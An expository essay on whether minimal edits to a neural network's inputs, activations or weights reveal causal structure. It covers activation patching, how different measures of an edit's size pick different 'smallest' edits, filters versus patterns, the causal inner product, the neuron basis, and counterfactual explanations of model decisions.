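# Minimal-change edits to neural representations as a test of causal structure

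## What is a minimal edit, and why might it reveal a cause?

A minimal edit is the smallest change, by some stated measure of size, that makes a neural network give a chosen output. The edit can change the input, the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, or the weights, which are the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Engineers make such edits to correct a language model's errors, and researchers make them as experiments. If a slight change at one place inside a model turns its answer from "Rome" to "Paris", it is natural to draw the causal conclusion that this place represents the city and that the edit changed the answer by changing that city.

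### Networks as causal models

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is a representation, and the individual numbers in it are activations. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate representation for every token at every layer. A site is one token position at one layer, where an experimenter can edit the representation.

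*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spells out the causal reading of such a system with a very small network:

$$R = f(X), \qquad S = g(R), \qquad Y = k(S)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $R$ and $S$ are the representations at two successive layers, and $Y$ is the output. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of the variables that directly influence it, and a set of such equations is a structural causal model. An intervention sets part of the system to a chosen value from outside while the rest runs as usual. For example, setting $S$ to $s^*$ replaces the equation $S = g(R)$ with $S = s^*$ and leaves $f$ and $k$ unchanged, so the output becomes $k(s^*)$. $R$ doesn't change, because influence runs only forward. An edit to the weights instead replaces the function $g$ with another function. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call fixing a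 value a hard intervention and replacing a function a soft one.

Even when researchers can see every activation in a model, observation can mislead them about what causes its answer. A falling barometer predicts a storm because low pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to distinguish observing a value from setting it. Similarly, a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from a representation, may read that property accurately from activations that do not influence the model's answer.

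Activation patching is the most common way to intervene on a model's internal activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites the activations at one chosen site with the saved ones from the Louvre prompt, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", the activations at that site carry information about which landmark the prompt names. The experimenter then repeats the test at other sites, one at a time.

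To measure the swing, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token. With $D$ for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}{D_{\text{Louvre}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

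so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it moved the answer all the way.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the model keeps track of the language, but could leave the landmark unchanged. Using the language model GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared swapping one landmark for another with adding random noise to the landmark's name. Noise produced a clear peak of patching effects in the early-middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping names.

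Patching can also test a whole hypothesis about how a network reaches its answers. An introduction by the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, and the hypothesis that it starts by summing the first two. On the input 1, 3, 5, the hypothesised algorithm has an intermediate sum of 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, the intermediate sum is 9 and the output is 15. Replacing the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second makes the algorithm output 9 + 5 = 14. The matching change in the network is to copy the activations that supposedly hold the intermediate sum from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5. If the network also outputs 14, the hypothesis has passed a test that it could easily have failed, since neither run gives 14 by itself. When matched interventions have matched effects throughout, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The intermediate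 sum is then a causal variable, meaning a quantity that the network computes and uses, so that changing it alone changes later computation in a predictable way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to explain what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm.

### From the smallest edit to the cause

Nothing in patching requires the change to be small. Heimersheim and Nanda say plainly that researchers who find a set of responsible components this way usually do not claim to have found the smallest set. Minimal editing adds that requirement, and the inference that people draw from it goes like this:

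1. The edit makes the network give the target output.
2. No smaller edit does.
3. So the edit changed the variable that causes the output, and changed nothing else.

The conclusion combines two claims. The first, relevance, is that the edited part matters to the output. The second, isolation, is that the edit changed only one variable. The two claims need different evidence, and either can be true without the other.

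Causal relevance is easy to show. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that interventions on individual neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram. An experimenter who searches until the output flips has also guaranteed in advance that the edit will change the output. In the adding network, by contrast, the algorithm determined that the answer should be 14 before anyone changed an activation.

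A tiny edit can have a strong effect yet reveal only some of the components that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". When the prompt is random words, restoring only that neuron to its value on "Nobel Peace" brings back "Prize", but restoring only the attention head does not. In a normal run, however, breaking either one destroys the answer. Restoring the neuron is enough because its restored value already includes the effect of the earlier components. An experimenter who looked only for the smallest sufficient edit would find the neuron and could miss the components it normally depends on.

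Isolation is harder to achieve, and researchers now score it separately. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that break representations into interpretable parts, gives the example of making a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the test in *RAVEL*. They replace part of one city's representation with the corresponding part from another city, such as Tokyo. Their Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute takes the new city's value, and their Iso score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values. They do not claim that any edit can score perfectly on both. For one thing, a city's country determines its continent, so the two can't always be changed separately.

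In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) edited representations in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, for sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should depend on the number of the subject ("boy") and not on the number of "keys". Separately trained probes measured how thoroughly each edit had changed the representation of the subject's number (completeness) and how little it had disturbed that of the number of "keys" (selectivity). Every method traded one against the other, and none did well at all layers. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, so that an edit that changes nothing does not rate well just because it is perfectly selective. Both scores depend on what probes can read from the representation, so they don't directly measure how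 the model uses it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports completeness and selectivity separately for two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. On one set of grammar tests, its own method had perfect completeness but lower selectivity than an older method.

A minimal edit can also provide evidence against a causal claim when it fails to change the output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) pushes a representation at a single site along the direction that a probe reads, and defends this choice partly because it is "the minimum-energy path". The paper argues that if even the most direct push does not change the output, anyone who believes the model is already controllable at that site must explain why. It checks that larger pushes also fail, and that random pushes of the same size do no better. This is a fair test of whether a direction that is good for reading a property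 is also good for writing it, which is all the paper uses it for. But the path is shortest with respect to the probe, which is not part of the network, so the model could still use the same property along some other direction.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

So far "smallest" has gone without a definition. Researchers use at least four.

- **Short distance.** The edited representation lies close to the original one, usually in ordinary straight-line length.
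- **Few coordinates.** The edit changes few individual activations or weights, by however much.
- **Few locations, or low rank.** The edit touches few sites, or it changes a weight matrix along few independent directions.
- **Few side effects.** The edit leaves the network's other variables and answers alone.

Only the last of these is isolation. The others are properties of the edit itself, and an experimenter can compute them without knowing what any activation means.

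A made-up case shows how far they can come apart. Take two sites, each with two activations $a$ and $b$. The model's score for placing Paris in Japan is $2a + b$, summed over both sites. Its score for Japanese as the language of Paris is $a + b$, also summed over both. The experimenter wants to raise the Japan score by 10, and would like the language to stay as it is. Each of these edits raises the Japan score by exactly 10:

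| Change to $(a, b)$ | Length | Activations changed | Sites changed | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add (2, 1) at both sites | 3.2 | 4 | 2 | +6 |
| add (4, 2) at one site | 4.5 | 2 | 1 | +6 |
| add (5, 0) at one site | 5 | 1 | 1 | +5 |
| add (5, −5) at both sites | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The shortest edit changes every activation, and it changes the language as well as the country. Restricting the edit to one site makes it longer, and restricting it to one activation makes it longer still. The only edit in the table that isolates the country also changes every activation, and it is more than three times as long as the shortest one. It is longer because raising $a$ and $b$ together, an efficient way to raise the Japan score, also raises the language score, and cancelling that rise adds length. The choice of how to measure length also affects the results.

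An edit with lower rank can also change more coordinates than one with higher rank. For example, adding the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2) to a two-by-two block of weights changes all four weights, but the edit has rank one because the second row is twice the first. Adding 1 to each of the two diagonal weights changes only two weights, but that edit has rank two.

In a real network, unlike in the table, the experimenter isn't given the right coordinates. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) steers the language a model answers in by editing a small number of learned features instead of raw activations. The paper warns that an edit can be sparse in a chosen basis and still affect several functions, because the model stores many features in overlapping form. It limits its causal claim accordingly. That seems right, because changing few features is evidence of isolation only to the extent that each feature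 represents one thing.

### Why the inference is attractive

It would be unfair to treat the inference as a plain blunder. Respectable theories of causation contain something that looks very much like it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause, restated in *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025), explicitly requires minimality. Roughly, some variables having the values they do is a cause of an outcome if changing them, while holding certain other facts fixed, would have prevented it, and if no smaller subset of those variables would pass the same test. The last condition excludes irrelevant variables. If Suzy's throw broke the bottle, her throw together with the colour of her hat is not a cause, because the throw alone passes the test. Trimming an edit to its smallest working size is a different operation, though it can feel like the same one. The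 minimality condition removes variables from a list that somebody has already written down. Shortening a vector does not do this, and in the table above it added language to the variables that changed.

Another precedent is the view of counterfactuals associated with the philosopher David Lewis. On this view, "if the Colosseum had been in Paris, the answer would have been different" is true if the answer differs in the possible worlds closest to ours in which the Colosseum is in Paris. Lewis's closeness is a judgement about whole worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave priority first to avoiding widespread violations of natural law, then to maximising the region of perfect match in particular facts, and then to avoiding small local violations. Philosophers still dispute how to weigh these criteria, and Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* offers counterexamples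 to Lewis's own weighting. Minimal edits instead measure closeness as the distance between two vectors. No theorem shows that the nearer vector belongs to the more similar world, so a minimal edit may not produce the closest world in Lewis's sense.

Lewis's account and the interventionist account also differ in how many settings of a variable a claim must hold for. Suppose $Y$ equals 3 only when $X$ is exactly 1.5, and $X$ is in fact 1.5. On Lewis's account, "if $X$ were between 1 and 3, $Y$ would be 3" is true, because the closest world where $X$ is in that range is the actual one. An interventionist, who defines causes by what happens under interventions, calls it false, because setting $X$ to 2 would not make $Y$ equal 3. The smallest edit likewise tests only the nearest setting that works, and other settings of the same supposed variable might behave quite differently.

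The inference from a minimal edit to a cause probably gets most of its authority from James Woodward's account of intervention, which requires a "surgical" change. To test whether $X$ causes $Y$, an intervention must take over $X$ completely, must not reach $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, must not share a common cause with $Y$ along such a route, and must leave the other causes of $Y$ as they were. The standard failure is the placebo effect, where giving patients a useless drug helps them recover through the act of treatment. A small edit sounds surgical, and in a neural network it is easy to make an edit that is surgical with respect to chosen activations, because an experimenter can overwrite them exactly and leave every other equation intact. But the same edit may be a poor intervention on which country the network represents Paris as being in. If those activations also carry the language,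 and the language has its own influence on the answer, the edit reaches the output by a second route, as the placebo did.

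## What decides which edit is the smallest?

In the table of edits to Paris and Japan, the shortest edit changed the city's language along with its country. The example was made up, but it wasn't unusual. When a score is a weighted sum of activations, the shortest edit that raises it depends only on the weights, regardless of what else those activations represent.

### Formulas for the smallest edit

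Let $h$ be a representation and $w$ the list of weights with which the model, or a probe, computes a score $w \cdot h$ from it. An edit adds a vector $\delta$ to $h$ and so raises the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose the score must rise by $t$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot \delta$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, with equality only when $\delta$ points the same way as $w$. The edit therefore can't be shorter than $t/\|w\|$, and exactly one edit is that short:

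$$\delta = \frac{t\,w}{\|w\|^2}$$

The smallest edit runs along $w$, the readout direction. In a deep network, the score is a nonlinear function of an early layer's activations, but close to the original representation it behaves like a weighted sum of them, with the gradient (the rate at which the score rises with each activation) in place of $w$. The formula therefore holds approximately for small edits.

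The approximation can fail badly for larger edits. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a vector added to a representation to change a model's behaviour. It steered the model for a different task at each of four lengths. An edit's effect may therefore change with its size, even if its direction stays the same.

Ordinary length also treats a unit of movement the same in every direction, although real representations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. A common alternative measures each movement against that natural variation. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the representations over some dataset, which holds the variance of every activation and the covariance of every pair. The squared size of an edit is then $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, so movement counts as small where representations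 vary a lot. To find the smallest edit, set the derivative of

$$\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta - 2\lambda\,(w \cdot \delta - t)$$

with respect to $\delta$ to zero. This gives $\delta = \lambda \Sigma w$, and the requirement $w \cdot \delta = t$ then fixes $\lambda$:

$$\delta = \frac{t\,\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

This edit is also the difference that an ordinary linear regression, fitted to predict $h$ from the score, would predict between two representations whose scores differ by $t$. ROME, a method for rewriting facts in a language model's weights, uses a covariance for a related reason, to limit the disturbance to other inputs.

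These are only two of many possible measures. Any positive-definite matrix $M$ can replace $\Sigma$, and the smallest edit then becomes $t\,Mw/(w^\top M w)$. For any edit $d$ that raises the score, however destructive, some such $M$ satisfies $Mw = d$, which makes $d$ the smallest edit by that measure. Calling an edit minimal therefore tells readers very little unless they know which measure was used and why.

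### A worked example

Suppose a representation has two activations and carries two variables, $s$ and $n$, in the form

$$h = (s + n,\; n)$$

A probe computes $s$ by subtracting the second activation from the first, so $w = (1, -1)$. Every edit that raises $s$ by 1 has the form $(1 + k,\; k)$, where $k$ is the change in $n$. The measure of size determines which $k$ gives the smallest edit, and only $k = 0$ changes $s$ without changing $n$.

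The squared length of the edit is $(1+k)^2 + k^2$, which is smallest at $k = -\tfrac12$. This gives the edit $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, which matches the formula $w/\|w\|^2$. Half of the edit's effect comes from raising the first activation, and the other half comes from lowering the second, which lowers $n$.

For the covariance-weighted edit, write $a$ for the variance of $s$, $b$ for the variance of $n$ and $c$ for their covariance. Then

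$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} a + b + 2c & b + c \\ b + c & b \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma w = (a + c,\; c), \qquad w^\top \Sigma w = a$$

and the edit is $(1 + c/a,\; c/a)$. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, this is $(1, 0)$, which isolates $s$ exactly. If $c/a = 0.5$, it is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which raises $n$ by a half. Starting from $s = 2$ and $n = 3$, so that $h = (5, 3)$, the edits compare as follows.

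| Edit | New $h$ | New $s$ | New $n$ | Length of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest: (0.5, −0.5) | (5.5, 2.5) | 3 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| $s$ alone: (1, 0) | (6, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| covariance-weighted, $c/a = 0.5$: (1.5, 0.5) | (6.5, 3.5) | 3 | 3.5 | 1.58 |

All three edits satisfy the probe equally well. But suppose the model's output is $s + 2n$, which starts at 8. Changing $s$ alone raises the output to 9, so the true effect of $s$ is 1. The shortest edit leaves the output at 8, so an experimenter would conclude that $s$ has no effect. The covariance-weighted edit raises it to 10, so they would estimate the effect as 2, double its true size.

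The second error is another form of the barometer mistake. The ratio $c/a$ is the slope of the line that predicts $n$ from $s$. In this dataset, $n$ is a half higher on average when $s$ is 1 higher, and the edit reproduces that average difference. The resulting representation looks natural, which may be useful, but the edit shows what tends to accompany a change in $s$ rather than what the change causes.

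### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists encountered the same two-variable case when they began training classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two measurement channels. The first picks up a brain signal plus a strong heartbeat, and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both channels equally strong weights. Anyone who read the weights as a map of the brain signal would wrongly conclude that the second channel contains it, a serious error if a surgeon is relying on the map.

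The weight vector $w$ is called a filter because it extracts the signal while cancelling everything else. The corresponding pattern shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. The filter and the pattern can differ greatly. In a second example, two experimental conditions have different averages in the first channel (1.5 and −1.5) and the same average in the second, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone correlates with the condition at 0.83, and the second at only 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, while the pattern is proportional to $(1, 0)$. An edit along the filter would therefore move the uninformative channel twice as far as the informative one.

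Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single extracted signal, the pattern is $\Sigma w/(w^\top \Sigma w)$. This is the covariance-weighted edit for $t = 1$. The covariance-weighted edit therefore moves a representation along the pattern, while the shortest edit moves it along the filter. The two directions agree if, for example, all the activations vary equally and independently, which is rare in brain recordings.

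A pattern is usually the better guide to an edit, because it describes how a variable shows up in the representation, not how to read it out. But the proof defines noise as whatever is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. When $n$ correlates with $s$, the pattern for $s$ also includes the part of $n$ that can be predicted from $s$, which produced the extra half in the worked example. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is only as correct as the decomposition of the data behind it.

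Methods for steering generative models often use one vector both to measure a concept and to remove it. A common recipe for erasing a concept takes the difference between the average representations with and without it, then subtracts each representation's component along that difference. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this recipe makes the smallest edit, measured by average squared straight-line distance, when the representations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix. In the general case, the best solution (a method known as LEACE) includes the covariance, because the average squared distance over the dataset depends on how widely the representations vary in each direction.

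*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) defines a minimal edit by its direction rather than its length. The method collects pairs of texts that differ mainly in one concept, finds the few directions that account for most of the differences between their representations, and allows edits only along those directions. In the worked example, pairs that differ only in $s$ would give the direction $(1, 0)$, and adding a fixed amount along it changes only $s$. Sood also describes setting the concept to a target value, which is less safe because the method reads the current value by projecting onto the same direction. That projection returns $s + n$, so the size of the change to $s$ would depend on $n$. The procedure includes checks that can reject a concept if its directions are unstable or entangled with other attributes.

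### The same network in other coordinates

The shortest edit also depends on the units of the activations. If we double the first activation in the worked example and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, the network still computes the same function. But the representation is now $(2(s+n),\; n)$, and the weights that recover $s$ are $(\tfrac12, -1)$. The shortest edit becomes $(0.4, -0.8)$, or $(0.2, -0.8)$ in the original units, which lowers $n$ by 0.8, compared with 0.5 before. If we instead divide the first activation by ten and multiply its weights by ten, the shortest edit is about $(0.99, -0.01)$ in the original units, which changes $s$ almost without changing $n$.

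If the two coordinates were $s$ and $n$, the shortest edit would change only $s$. But an experimenter who already had those coordinates would not need the edit to find $s$.

Covariance weighting removes this dependence, because $\Sigma$ changes along with the coordinates and the edit is the same in all of them. The edit depends on the dataset instead. For the same network, it isolates $s$ if $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated in the dataset's text, but not if they are correlated.

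Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain why this keeps happening in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix $A$ turns every representation $h$ into $Ah$, an edit $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$, but a readout $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed) to give the same score. Readouts and edits are therefore different kinds of object, although computers store them in the same format. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. They prove that no conversion works in all coordinates without one.

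Trained language models have some of this freedom. An attention head compares token positions by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, and only the product affects the output. In ordinary attention, any invertible transformation of the queries leaves the function unchanged if the keys are transformed to compensate. The lengths of queries or keys, and the angles among them, can therefore differ between models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to the angles between them. It could discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. The residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, does not have this freedom, so edits there avoid this particular ambiguity. But representations in the residual stream grow longer in later layers, so an edit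 of a given length is a smaller relative change in a late layer than in an early one.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, so the lengths in it are facts about the actual network. But they reply that these facts concern the weights and not the function, and that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. That seems right, because the causes of a model's answers should not change when someone changes the units of measurement. An engineer who only needs to correct one model can still use whatever edit works.

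### The causal inner product

Training does not supply the inner product needed to measure length, but perhaps the concepts themselves can. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) develops this idea for the last step of a language model. The model has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary, and the logit of that word is $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$, where $\lambda$ is the final representation. Transforming all the word vectors by any invertible matrix, and the final representations by its inverse transpose, leaves every probability unchanged.

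"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" gives each concept two vectors. The measurement vector for male-to-female is the direction that the difference between "king" and "queen" shares with the difference between "man" and "woman", and it corresponds to $w$. The intervention vector must raise the concept's own score without changing the score of any concept that can vary independently of it. For male-to-female, language is one such concept, because "king" and "queen" have the French counterparts "roi" and "reine". In the worked example, the measurement vector of $n$ is $(0, 1)$. The edit $(1, 0)$ leaves the score of $n$ unchanged because it is perpendicular to that vector, but the shortest edit changes it.

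A causal inner product is one that makes the measurement vectors of independently variable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that, given enough such concepts, it converts each measurement vector into the right intervention vector. To estimate it, they assume that learning the language of a randomly drawn word tells one almost nothing about its gender. Together with a convenient choice of scale, this leads to the inverse covariance of the word vectors:

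$$\text{intervention vector} \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \times \text{measurement vector}$$

This edit is also minimal. Among edits that produce the wanted change, it minimises $\delta^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,\delta$, the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, so it disturbs the relative scores of words as little as possible. Logits are the same in all coordinates, so the result doesn't depend on units, which makes this a much better definition of "small" than raw length. But it weights rare and common words equally, and it applies to the final representation, after nearly all of the model's computation.

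The assumption about language and gender is again the condition $c = 0$. Park and colleagues state it for words drawn evenly from the vocabulary, because such concepts may well correlate in natural text. If French text were mostly about men, for example, a probe for French could learn to use gender as well. They also say they have no principle for choosing one causal inner product, since their conditions leave one free number per dimension.

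*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this proposal, using the inner product to place words and contexts in one shared space. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that the perpendicular vectors reported in support of the proposal are mostly a by-product of the method. Using this inner product is equivalent to multiplying the word vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance and then measuring ordinary angles. The multiplication, called whitening, spreads the vectors out as evenly as possible, and in spaces with very many dimensions even random vectors are nearly perpendicular. When they repeated the analysis from a follow-up paper, the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They found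 the same geometry for nonsense categories (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine") and for word vectors from an untrained model.

This is strong evidence that perpendicular vectors don't confirm that the inner product has found the model's own concepts. It is weaker evidence against the edits, because judging them requires making them and measuring their side effects. An inner product could pass that test even if it produced the same geometry for nonsense.

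### Counting coordinates

Researchers who want a sparse edit often replace length with a count of the coordinates that change, or with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. The L1 penalty is easier to optimise and still pushes most changes to zero.

For a weighted sum, the smallest edit under L1 puts the whole change on the activation with the largest weight. In the worked example the two weights are equally large, so there is a tie. The edit $(1, 0)$ has L1 size 1, and so does $(0, -1)$, which leaves $s + n$ unchanged and lowers $n$ by 1. Both edits change one activation, so they also tie on the number of coordinates changed. A change of units breaks the tie for L1. Halving the scale of the first activation gives it the larger weight, so the L1 edit isolates $s$. Doubling the scale instead gives the second activation the larger weight, so the L1 edit lowers $n$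 by a full unit.

The number of coordinates an edit changes is the same in any units, but it can change when the axes are rotated. Suppose we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to $h_1 - h_2$ and the other to $h_1 + h_2$. Then $s$ depends only on the first, so the sparsest edit changes only that coordinate. In the original coordinates, this edit is $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, the shortest edit from before, which lowers $n$ by a half. The rotation preserves all lengths, but the sparsest edit can no longer isolate $s$.

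It also matters what the penalty applies to. Haufe and colleagues recommend an L1 penalty on the pattern if there is reason to think a signal reaches only a few channels, and they warn that this is fundamentally different from making the filter sparse. In the worked example, the pattern of $s$ needs one activation when $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated, while the filter needs two because the second cancels $n$.

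A sparsity penalty needs a basis, a set of axes along which to count changes. The natural candidates are single neurons and learned features. Sood describes LinEAS, a steering method that uses a sparsity penalty to select a small set of neurons. Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each representation from a few features in a long list. The autoencoder's training penalises the number or size of active features, so its axes depend on that penalty and the training data as well as the model. An edit that changes one learned feature can change thousands of activations, and an edit that changes one activation can change many learned features.

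### Single neurons as a basis

A neuron in the usual sense is a unit inside a language model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which alternate with attention. Each neuron passes its own input through a nonlinear function, so rotating neurons into one another would generally change what the network computes. This gives some reason to treat the neuron axes, unlike those of the residual stream, as part of the network's structure rather than an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Researchers still avoided them for years because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that avoiding them had been a mistake.

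Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Cammarata made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 rated about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 2026 estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one calls a single job.

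Anthropic published a more direct test in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they steered models by adding neurons' output vectors to representations, which worked about as well as trained methods.

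If most neurons have one main job, an edit to one neuron is less likely to mix variables than an edit to an arbitrary direction. But a neuron with one job can still contribute to several facts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Reducing the neuron's activation on a prompt about passwords doesn't change the answer about the Gospel, but reducing its output weights would weaken both answers, even though that edit changes only one neuron, which represents one thing.

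Models also rely on a large number of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They add that some neurons have several unrelated roles. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest.

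Single facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. In a close case, changing only the most effective neuron may be the sparsest edit that flips the answer, but it alters just one of many contributions to that answer.

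## What does the smallest change to an input explain?

Editing a model's input avoids one difficulty of editing neurons and directions, because the coordinates of an input often already have names. If a bank's model takes an applicant's salary and savings, nobody has to work out what those two numbers represent. But the smallest change that reverses the bank's decision can still mislead people, because they can easily confuse which inputs the model's decision depends on with what would happen in the world if the applicant's salary went up.

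### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed using small input changes to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant can use this counterfactual explanation without understanding the model, and the bank can give it without publishing the model's weights.

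To find such an explanation for an input $x$, they keep the model $f$ fixed and search for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises the gap between the model's score for $x'$ and the target score $y'$, and the second is the distance between $x'$ and the original input. They solve for $x'$ repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the score is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

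They suggest, as a first choice of distance, adding up the absolute changes in the inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from its median in the dataset). This is the sparse L1 penalty from the previous section with the units removed, so a change of a given size adds less to the distance when the input varies widely.

The choice of distance measure can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted an above-average result for one white student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0, and they looked for the smallest change that would lower the prediction to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the student's grade average became −1.6 and the exam score 45.9. When they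 adjusted for how widely each input varies, the values became 3.5 and 33.1. The first explanation relies almost entirely on the grade average, which it lowers to an impossible value, while the second relies on the exam score. Both are correct about the network, which would predict an average result for either set of values, but neither shows which input matters more.

For the black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual with a valid value for race always changed their race to white. Wachter and colleagues conclude that how the network treats these students depends on race. This inference is sound for the distances they use, because every changed input adds to the distance and the nearest solution therefore never includes a change that doesn't help. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the network ignores race. The counterfactuals for white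 students left race unchanged, even though the same network used it.

None of this requires knowing what causes what in the world, which Wachter and colleagues count as an advantage. They give the example of someone who believes a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. It may be true that the believer would not have trusted a Leo, but that is a fact about the believer, not about star signs.

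### The same computation as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Usually it is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier now puts in a different class. DeepFool, one method for producing adversarial examples, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier put it in a different class. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name".

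If counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks use the same computation, it is puzzling that the explanations clarify a model's decisions while the attacks make them look inexplicable. Wachter and colleagues suggest two reasons. Attacks use unsuitable distance measures, which favour tiny changes to many pixels over larger changes to a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

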